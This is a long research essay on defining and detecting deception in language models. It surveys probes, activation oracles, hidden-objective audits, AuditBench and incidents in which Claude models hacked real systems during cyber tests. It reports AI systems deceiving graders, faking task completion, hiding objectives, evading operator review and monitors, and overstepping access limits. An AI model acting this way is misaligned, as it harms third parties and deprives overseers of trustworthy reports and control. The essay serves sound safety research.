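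A correlate of deception can be enough for a monitor that faces the same kinds of lie every day, but not for an internal definition meant to cover unforeseen strategies, because nobody can know in advance whether the correlation will hold for them. A detector that works on more kinds of deception is more likely to be tracking a common cause, provided that the test examples are labelled correctly. If they may not be, a failure to transfer is hard to interpret. In the Anthropic Fellows study, for example, the detectors may have failed because some of the supposed lies were honest. What a detector responds to also matters if developers use it to shape a model's behaviour. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training on a detector's verdict can produce either honesty or undetected deception, depending partly on the detector's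 accuracy.

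## What audits of a model's internals can establish

A probe that recognises false denials of a hidden goal works only if someone knows which goal to ask about. An audit can begin without that knowledge. To find out what a model is representing or pursuing, the auditor (sometimes another model) looks for anything unusual in its behaviour or activations and then judges what it means.

In the backup example, a probe might flag the assistant's report as a likely falsehood. An auditor might also find that, while writing the report, the assistant was representing something nobody had thought to look for, such as when someone would next open the files. The auditor would then have to decide whether this was part of a plan or a passing association. Audits could therefore help a definition based on internal states cover unforeseen strategies, but only if auditors interpret such findings correctly.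 Researchers can test whether auditors do so by giving them models with hidden information or behaviour that someone else already knows about.

### Tools for reading and changing activations

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features, each a fixed list of numbers, and rebuilds every activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total weight on the features. Suppose an activation is (4, 3), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly as 4 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1), with a total weight of 7, or as 5 × (0.8, 0.6), with a total weight of 5. Training favours the second option because its total weight is lower.

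The features have no names at first, so an auditor or a language model reads the passages that activate each feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "error messages". The auditor can then list the features that are active when the assistant writes its report.

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers train to answer questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual method. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholders, and researchers insert one activation at each placeholder. The oracle then answers in words. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard training data include conversations, classification tasks and a task of predicting the text just before or after the activations. Training takes little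 compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports using about a million examples and 90 chip-hours to train an oracle for a model with 70 billion parameters.

Anthropic used an oracle to extract a secret word from the activations of a model that had learned to play Taboo, a game in which it gives hints for the word without saying it. An auditor can also use an oracle to ask about a model's beliefs. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", and also asked with the options reversed in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

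Steering changes a model's activations instead of reading them. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest reply, and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then add the difference to the model's activations while it works on something else. If the backup assistant began to report failures after researchers weakened its representation of "nobody will check", this would be evidence that the representation had affected its reports.

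### The hidden-objective auditing game

Several later studies build on Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The model first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, to dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so, and it then acted on the other five too. Anthropic asked four teams of researchers, who didn't know the objective, to find what connected these habits.

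Three teams succeeded, and the team with only black-box access failed. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* cites that failure as evidence of the limits of black-box monitoring. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier successes on this task relied heavily on access to the training data, so access to internals may not have made the difference.

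Researchers later repeated the game with an AI agent as the auditor. The agent succeeded when its sparse autoencoder was trained on the same text as the model, including the invented documents, and failed when the autoencoder's training text omitted those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been an indirect way to search the training data, which would not help an auditor find a goal that no document describes.

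Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the audit again with tools trained only on general text. Agents could now identify the objective without the training data if they had a new tool that describes activations in words. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them. The new tool's weakness was that its results depended on which layer it read. When the researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the model, its descriptions mentioned reward models, but when they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases and never reward models.

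### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one hidden behaviour can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many replies, while others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain settings. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them only replies that kept the behaviour hidden or by also showing them confessions marked as bad examples.

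The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and, in most conditions, use one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any matched the hidden behaviour. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tools were black-box. They used a helper model to write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on them and gave the agent the results. This raised the success rate to 58.0 per cent when the audited model continued raw text outside any chat, and to 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's next message.

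In this study, white-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones, but their effect compared with chat alone depended on how the model had learned its secret. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the study more simply, as a case where white-box methods failed to help an auditing agent.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of five white-box tools on success |
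|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Good examples only | Changed by less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | Fell by 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Good and bad examples | Fell by 3.8 points |

These averages include honesty steering, which cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. Oracles were among the more useful white-box tools. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation. For the version that had learned this from documents and seen only good examples, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an oracle, but 15 with each of two black-box tools.

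The agent sometimes failed even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence.

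The benchmark may also favour black-box tools, because the agent was looking for behaviours, some of which appear in ordinary conversation. A thought that the model never acts on would be much harder to find with such tools. In a real audit, nobody would know which of the agent's ten guesses was right.

Interpretation is a problem for behavioural audits too. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five versions of Claude, including three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic without hiding it. Working with an automated agent, he classified all five correctly in under two hours. The agent alone exposed only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but left this evidence out when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result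 is only weak evidence that audits would catch models that hide their aims.

### Censored Chinese models

Researchers had planted the secrets in all these models. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied secrets that researchers had not planted. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. Qwen models still sometimes answer truthfully about subjects such as the treatment of Uyghurs, so they must have learned at least some of the facts. The researchers used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts relevant to 90 questions, then counted how many appeared in two Qwen models' answers over ten attempts at each question.

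The smaller model revealed 26 per cent of the facts by default and 73 per cent after training on general honesty data. Since that data did not cover the sensitive topics, the facts must already have been stored in the model. Simple prompting also worked well, including on much larger models. One method had the model continue a transcript in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question and an "Unbiased AI" speaks next. Another placed 16 truthful answers on other topics before the question. Random chat examples also helped, so these methods may work mainly by disrupting the model's tendency to conceal facts. None of them eliminated false answers.

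The white-box results were mixed. The researchers removed words about China when labelling the sparse autoencoder's features, so that the labels could not serve as a keyword search. Most of the remaining features reflected only the words the model was reading. The best way to detect false answers was to show a model its own reply as if another model had written it, which worked almost as well as using an uncensored judge. Probes came close to this on the smaller model but did worse on the larger one. Asking the smaller model directly whether it had been inaccurate was useless, because it said yes more often after truthful replies than after false ones.

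Black-box methods accounted for most of the success here, but the researchers already knew which topics to ask about and had the correct answers. This made their task easier than discovering that a model has a secret in the first place.

### How oracles compare with reading the transcript

An oracle lets an auditor ask about a new suspicion without training a new probe, but its answers can be poor evidence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but made-up details when asked to be specific. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that about half of free-text answers were too general to check. In tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, simple rewordings of a question also raised or lowered their oracles' scores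 by up to 10 per cent.

Many of the oracle's apparent successes may come from text inversion, in which it reconstructs the words near an activation and answers from those. If an auditor asked whether the backup assistant knew that the backup had failed, the oracle might reconstruct the log's words "backup failed" and answer yes, which anyone reading the log could have guessed. A "no" is also inconclusive, because an activation can contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words.

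In August 2026, the research lab Transluce published work on scaling oracles to models with a trillion parameters. The work included an oracle for a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) later compared this oracle with other methods on tests of misconduct such as lying under pressure, flattery and cheating on coding tasks.

| Method | Average AUROC |
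|---|---|
| Observer, trained to answer questions about the model | 0.907 |
| Asking the model after honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original model | 0.776 |

The oracle did slightly worse than a model that saw only the transcript. All the questions had two possible answers and concerned misconduct that the researchers had already named, so the comparison does not show how well an oracle would work in an open-ended search.

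The observer is a role that the researchers added to Qwen, alongside the user and the assistant. They trained it to predict and explain the assistant's behaviour, using answers based on what the assistant did. Two larger models given the same training reached only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer benefits from sharing Qwen's internals. But the observer might only have learned to model the assistant's behaviour. The researchers say their results do not show that it can report internal states that never affect what the assistant writes, and they did not test it on models with a trained hidden goal.

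### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used evidence from the model's internals when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly to check whether the model recognised safety tests without saying so. Such a model might behave well only because it is being tested.

The auditors used the new tool from the repeated auditing game, a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a short description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, which researchers measure as:

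share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A score of 0 means the tool does no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 is perfect. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The auditor doesn't ask the tool a question, so she doesn't need to know what to look for, and her wording can't influence its description. But training does not directly reward descriptions for being true.

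In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and it never mentioned suspecting a test in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present. However, the tool's description of the model's activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the researchers described the model's activations at 50 random points in each transcript. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the descriptions referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 per cent of transcripts were test-aware, and on seven of those 10, no suspicion appeared in the model's output. In a sample of 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, two transcripts (4 per cent) were test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

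Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. When they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test, measured awareness rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. This check is partly circular, because the tool may only have described what the researchers had added. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. The tool might have been responding to test-like wording rather than to the model's belief that it was being tested. The researchers tried to prevent this by not counting descriptions that mentioned only a task's format.

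The researchers concluded that the tool can detect when a model is aware of being tested but doesn't say so, and can show which tests prompt more of this awareness. It cannot measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail evaluation, the tool detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing. The finding makes good behaviour in these tests less reassuring, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 would behave worse elsewhere or that it had a hidden goal.

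The same audit also included a case of possible deception. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the point where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, confirmed that the model had relied more on its own answer than on the tool's.

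That method supports the explanation of where 491 came from, but it does not test the judgement about planning, which depends on where references to deception appeared. That judgement matters more under some definitions than others. If the reply implied that the tool had returned 491, and the model had registered that this was untrue, the reply would be a knowing falsehood with or without a plan, but it would not necessarily be strategic deception.

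The tool produced a more incriminating description in the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Asked to write a script without macros, the model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". According to the descriptions, it was thinking about how a grader would score the work and meant the line to mislead that grader. A close reader of the script could have seen that the line was false, but nothing the model wrote revealed its purpose. The auditors did not have to anticipate this trick to find it, which is the kind of generality that supporters of internal definitions hope for.

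### Checking descriptions with causal tests

It is hard to know when to believe such a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their tool's claims about ordinary passages of text and found that a substantial share were false, and that accuracy improved little during training. Claims were true more often when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several points in a passage. Auditors use the same rules of thumb to judge claims about what a model is thinking, but nobody has been able to check whether the rules work for those claims.

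Causal tests provide evidence that does not depend on how plausible a description sounds. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 received a formula that rewarded even numbers, then a user's request for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a tool's description of the activation at the end of the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions of the description back into activations and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers much more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect.

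This is good evidence that the model's representation of the reward affected its choice. It is weaker evidence that the description was exactly right, because any hint of a penalty might make a model follow instructions more carefully. Steering can also fail. When the researchers tried to change the model's planned rhyme in a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", they succeeded only about half the time. Steering can also create the behaviour an auditor is looking for, as the false confessions in AuditBench show.

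Descriptions and causal tests therefore suit different stages of an audit. A description can suggest a danger nobody had named, while a causal test can only check a suspicion the auditor already has. A causal test also requires behaviour that the intervention can change. If the backup assistant planned to corrupt the files only after its next update, steering might not change anything it did before then, and the auditor would have only the description as evidence.

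## Dangerous conduct without a deceptive thought

A model can do serious harm while believing everything it says and without trying to mislead anyone. An evaluator who could read a model's beliefs and aims perfectly would find every knowing falsehood and every strategic deception, but could still approve a dangerous model.

### Deception assembled from innocent steps

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If deceiving its operators would help a system reach its goals, that fact remains true whatever the developers have trained the system to think. A system that is good at exploiting useful facts in general may come to exploit this one, even if each step that leads it there is ordinary problem-solving.

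He illustrates this with a story about an AI that designs experiments for a laboratory run by humans. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that resembles deception, including thoughts about how the operators review its instructions. The system notices that long instructions lead to long delays, but its reasoning stalls because it cannot think about the cause, which is the operators' review. It treats the stall as another obstacle and tries a technique that has worked elsewhere, rewriting the problem as an abstract network and searching for a route to the goal. Some points in the network stand for operators, with numbers for how carefully each one checks. The search produces a schedule in which the system sends a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday.

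The developers could not easily extend their ban to abstract networks, because the same technique helps the system play strategy games and route computer traffic. Soares thinks this difficulty is general. Training a system to avoid obvious deception barely reduces its abilities, but training it not to combine useful techniques in new ways would severely limit them. Success with a weak system is therefore poor evidence about a stronger one, which has more techniques to combine. In an extreme version, the system writes a second AI to do the work and leaves out its own aversion to deception, an omission that is not in itself deceptive.

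The laboratory schedule meets some internal definitions of dangerous behaviour but not others. It contains no knowing falsehood, because the system states nothing false. It may not be strategic deception either, since the system needs the operators only to check less, not to believe anything in particular. But under Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the system intends to avoid the operators' review, because it would not bother with the schedule if they were going to approve everything anyway. An evaluator who could identify intentions in this sense would find the plan, while a detector that looks for deceptive thoughts would miss it.

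Soares calls his story fanciful and does not claim that the problem is insoluble. Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the system's easiest way around the ban would be a translation into networks rather than something more mundane. Soares agreed that the question was fair. Xu also pointed out that many researchers want to train models to report their internal states faithfully, which goes further than penalising deception. Soares replied that shallow training of this kind would have a similar weakness, because a system might understand its own reasoning but not care about reporting it.

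Soares sees two solutions. Developers could give a system goals that deception would not serve, so that it could consider deceiving them and correctly decide against it. Or they could make sure that its techniques never combine in a way that exploits the benefits of deception. He thinks the second solution requires a much deeper understanding of the system's reasoning than most people expect.

Some commenters on the essay replied that the system in the story applies its intelligence to only one goal, the laboratory work, while its honesty is just a set of reflexes. They argued that a system that also valued integrity would use its intelligence to protect it. They compared such a system to the managers of a principled business. If someone proposed letting a computer search choose the company's plans and hiring contractors to carry them out, the managers would recognise the proposal as a way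 around their rules and insist on checking the plans first.

The reply is that developers would struggle to instil this value. Inventing a new technology is a concrete aim, but "never deceive" rules out a large and irregular category of conduct with unclear boundaries. Simple penalties for deception would probably teach the system reflexes, which it might later treat as obstacles. It is also hard to distinguish a penalty for deceiving from a penalty for getting caught.

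Defenders of the reply answer that two values can be stable together. Suppose a system tries to maximise log A + log B, where A is the effort it puts into the task, B is the effort it puts into honesty, and the two must add up to 1. It does best by giving each a half, and its score falls without limit as B approaches zero, however much effort goes into the task. This shows that such a system is possible, but not that anyone could train one, and the idea's main defender admitted that he knew of no procedure certain to work. An evaluator persuaded by the reply would have to look for a commitment to honesty and test whether it still governs plans the system has put into an unfamiliar form.

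### Sincere misalignment

When a model believes its harmful conduct is good, what it says about that conduct matches what it believes. Suppose the backup assistant comes to think that customers are safer if no record of them survives. It deletes the backups and reports that it has protected the customers. A perfect lie detector would not flag this report, just as it would not flag a persona's denial of a hidden goal that the persona does not believe it has.

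*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compares two small models that behaved almost identically. Both were hostile when someone asked about one harmless topic and helpful otherwise. The "Liar" gave no reason for its hostility, while the "Fanatic" first wrote reasons that presented the hostility as protecting the user. A probe for dangerous intent read each model's activations just before the model answered. The table shows how often the probe flagged each version of a 7-billion-parameter model as deceptive.

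| Layers the probe read | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16 to 21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22 to 31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

The probe separated the Liar, but not the Fanatic, from the unmodified model. But it is imprecise, because it often raised false alarms on the unmodified model. A second probe, which read the activations after each model had written its own response up to the final answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

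It is less clear that the Fanatic escaped detection because of what it believed. It scored 10.05 on the second probe's scale, where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score that high suggests that the activations were unlike those the probe was trained on. When the model processed hand-written reasons with the same meaning instead of its own, the probe flagged it every time. Haralambiev concludes that the evasion depended on the particular words the Fanatic produced, and does not claim that either model was truly misaligned.

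The paper also proves that no efficient probe could do better than guessing under two assumptions. The first, which is standard in cryptography, is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and their existence implies that pseudorandom functions exist, whose outputs nobody can efficiently tell from random ones without a secret key. The second assumption is that the model's trigger, the rule that decides which inputs set off the harmful behaviour, is built from a pseudorandom function.

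If a detector could predict the trigger on new inputs with probability ½ + ε, anyone could use it to tell the function's outputs from truly random ones, because on random outputs the detector would be right exactly half the time. This would contradict the definition of a pseudorandom function.

The experiment doesn't show that a real model's trigger would be this complex. The trigger in both models was the topic of the question, which any reader can recognise. Haralambiev suggests that learning to justify its behaviour could push a model towards more complex triggers, but leaves open how complex they actually are. A lying model with such a trigger would be just as hard to predict, so the theorem isn't specific to sincere models. The theorem also may not extend to probes, because a model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger applies. Its activations may therefore contain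 the answer even when it can't be predicted from the input, unless the model also disguises that computation.

The conceptual problem remains without the theorem, but its importance depends on what the model expects of other people. A fanatic that expects opposition has a reason to lie about its plans, and definitions of deception would then apply, but one that expects agreement will explain its views to anyone who asks. The hardest case to find is a model whose harmful belief appears only in situations nobody has tested. Haralambiev cites earlier research at Anthropic on models that misbehaved in some contexts and seemed truly aligned in others. Those researchers thought such models might not know they were misaligned, and found them less worrying because their behaviour was inconsistent.

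### Recklessness in the Claude incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Each model had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic judged the conduct misaligned, citing recklessness (a willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task) and biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing). It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

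Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but it still downloaded user records and deleted an account. When researchers replayed the transcript and interrupted it to ask whether the model was authorised to do this, it said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, the model always conceded that its actions were not permitted. It had apparently relied on an assumption that it never examined, so an evaluator with perfect access to its beliefs might have found only a careless mistake. In reruns, the model acted against the company 69 per cent of the time. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

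Claude Mythos 5 is harder to classify. It published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described all this as a simulation. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions.

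The researchers also edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, then let the model continue. When they did this just before the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside its test environment in about 45 per cent of runs, roughly as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live computer on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Merely probable harm to strangers seems to have made little difference to what it did.

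Momentum may be part of the explanation. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model in 90 per cent of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier.

Interpretability tools gave weak evidence that the model doubted what it wrote. In 44 of the 234 actions in which the model called the environment simulated, a tool that describes activations in words produced descriptions suggesting the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as inconclusive because its descriptions can contain made-up details. If the model knew the internet was real, some of its reasoning was knowingly false. Otherwise, its belief was sincere and the fault lay in how it reached that belief, which reading the belief alone would not reveal. In July, Anthropic had reported that the models attacked real targets because they thought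 they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

The biased reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which looks for sabotage and reckless conduct. It flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. After researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A deliberate lie could have had the same effect, but Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

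### Omission and true but misleading statements

A report can mislead through what it leaves out or how it arranges true facts, as in case C. Definitions of deception based on a model's internal states miss such a report when it results from habit rather than an attempt to mislead.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how an institution's aims change the way models present the same facts. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and gave each scenario three facts in favour and three against. Twelve model configurations summarised the facts twice, once as neutral advisers and once for an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. The researchers did not instruct the models to mislead.

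The models rarely dropped unfavourable facts. The institution's aim raised the share of favourable facts in the summary, minus the share of unfavourable ones, by at most 0.03, or about one fact in every eleven summaries. Order and wording changed more. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points. A framing score rose by 0.15 to 0.30. It gives each presented fact 1 for wording that suits the institution (such as "just $8,900" for a maximum of $8,900), 0 for neutral wording and −1 for wording that works against it.

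Every sentence in a misleading summary can be true, so a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would find nothing. The model may have planned to mislead the reader, or it may have imitated the style of sales material. Measures of the text alone cannot distinguish between the two or show whether any reader formed a false belief.

Shi and colleagues apply the same distinction between fabrication, omission and distortion to sources and promises. A model can invent a source, hide that it generated a claim without looking it up, or quote a real source out of context. It can also promise to support an ally while planning an attack, stay silent about its conflicting intentions, or make a commitment it can technically keep but that implies more than it will deliver.

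Agents that carry out long tasks have many opportunities to mislead the people who rely on their reports. Zhang and colleagues asked agents to forward an email with a return label attached, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, sent it and reported that it had sent the label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

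Zhang and colleagues check such reports against a record of what the agent saw and did. They label a report as concealment if it omits an important fact that the agent already knew, and either implies that it is complete or should have included the fact for some other reason. They label it as equivocation if it is evasive or dismissive about a problem the agent had already observed. They judge what the agent knew by when the evidence appeared, so the result of running a program counts as known only from the next turn. Neither label requires them to establish the agent's intentions. They had so few real examples of concealment and equivocation that they used a language model to generate more for training their probes.

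After the Aletheia's Quest contest, EleutherAI described some important forms of deception, including omission and distorted reporting in long tasks, as "still off the map". Current definitions and tests work best when someone can compare a single claim with an established belief.

An evaluator with perfect access to an agent's beliefs still could not tell from them alone which omissions matter. After several hours of work, an agent knows thousands of things it does not report, and nearly all of these omissions are harmless. The evaluator could confirm that the backup assistant knew about the corrupt files, but to decide whether it should have mentioned them, she would also have to consider what the employee needed to know.

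### Wider definitions and their costs

Evaluators could extend a definition of deception to cover more of this conduct, but each extension requires them to establish something new.

| What the definition adds | Where it helps most | What an evaluator must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | Sincere misalignment | What the model is trying to achieve, and that this is harmful |
| Disregard for harm or truth | Recklessness and careless reporting | What the model knew, and that it gave this too little weight |
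| Precursors of deception | Deception that has not started yet | That the model has the precursor, and that the danger cannot arise without it |
| Harmful effects | All four cases, once the effects appear | What happened, and how the model contributed |

Evaluators can look for deception without deciding which goals are good, because deception is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says. They lose this advantage if they widen the definition to include harmful goals. The Fanatic's goal is protective by its own standards, so someone else has to judge that it is harmful. Even with probes that can classify hidden goals, such as those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, someone has to name the goal first. Widening the definition would not have helped with the Claude incidents either, because the models were pursuing the exercise their testers had set.

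Disregard for harm describes those incidents better. Evaluators can test for it as Anthropic did, by changing the evidence of harm and observing whether the model's behaviour changes. This doesn't require reading the model's activations, but evaluators do have to decide how likely harm must be before a model should stop. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent and carried on.

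The tests also have to seem real to the model. In later simulations, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. These rates may therefore be weak evidence of how the models would treat people they believed to be real.

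*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers a way to measure disregard for truth. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who described bullshit as speech that aims to influence people without regard to whether it is true. The measure compares the probability p that a model privately gives each statement with whether the model claims that the statement is true:

index = 1 − |(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ × √(q(1 − q))|

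Here μ₁ is the average p of the statements the model labels true, and μ₀ is the average p of those it labels false. The standard deviation of p is σ, and q is the share of statements the model labels true.

Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so σ is 0.4. If it honestly calls the first two true and the others false, the index is 1 − |0.8 / 0.4 × 0.5| = 0. A consistent liar would reverse these answers and also score 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model that called the first and third statements true would score 1, because its claims would be uncorrelated with its beliefs. The index is undefined for the assistant in case D, which always claims success, because it never calls anything false. Evaluators also need reliable estimates of p, so they face the usual problems of measuring a model's beliefs.

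The laboratory story shows how Hubinger's precursor checks could fail, because the developers had already trained the system not to think about the operators' review. The system got around the ban with general skills that developers would not want to remove. Hubinger's usual example of what to check for is myopia, which means that a model cares only about its present task. Myopia would not prevent recklessness either, since a myopic model may be more willing to harm others to finish its task.

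The definition could cover all four cases if it counted conduct as dangerous when it was deceptive or had seriously harmful effects. Suppose an internal test catches 60 per cent of dangerous cases and an effect-based test catches 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, both tests miss 20 per cent of cases (0.4 × 0.5), so together they catch 80 per cent. If they wrongly flag 1 and 2 per cent of harmless cases, together they wrongly flag about 3 per cent. In practice, the misses may not be independent. For example, both tests would miss a sincerely misaligned model that has not yet done any damage.

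The difficulty of checking effects depends on what evaluators can observe. They can compare an agent's report with a complete log fairly easily, and the JANUS method works when they already know all the relevant facts. Finding harm in a large collection of records is much harder. Before its July report, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a January incident, which it found only in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found no other incidents of similar or worse severity, but it could find only conduct that had already happened.
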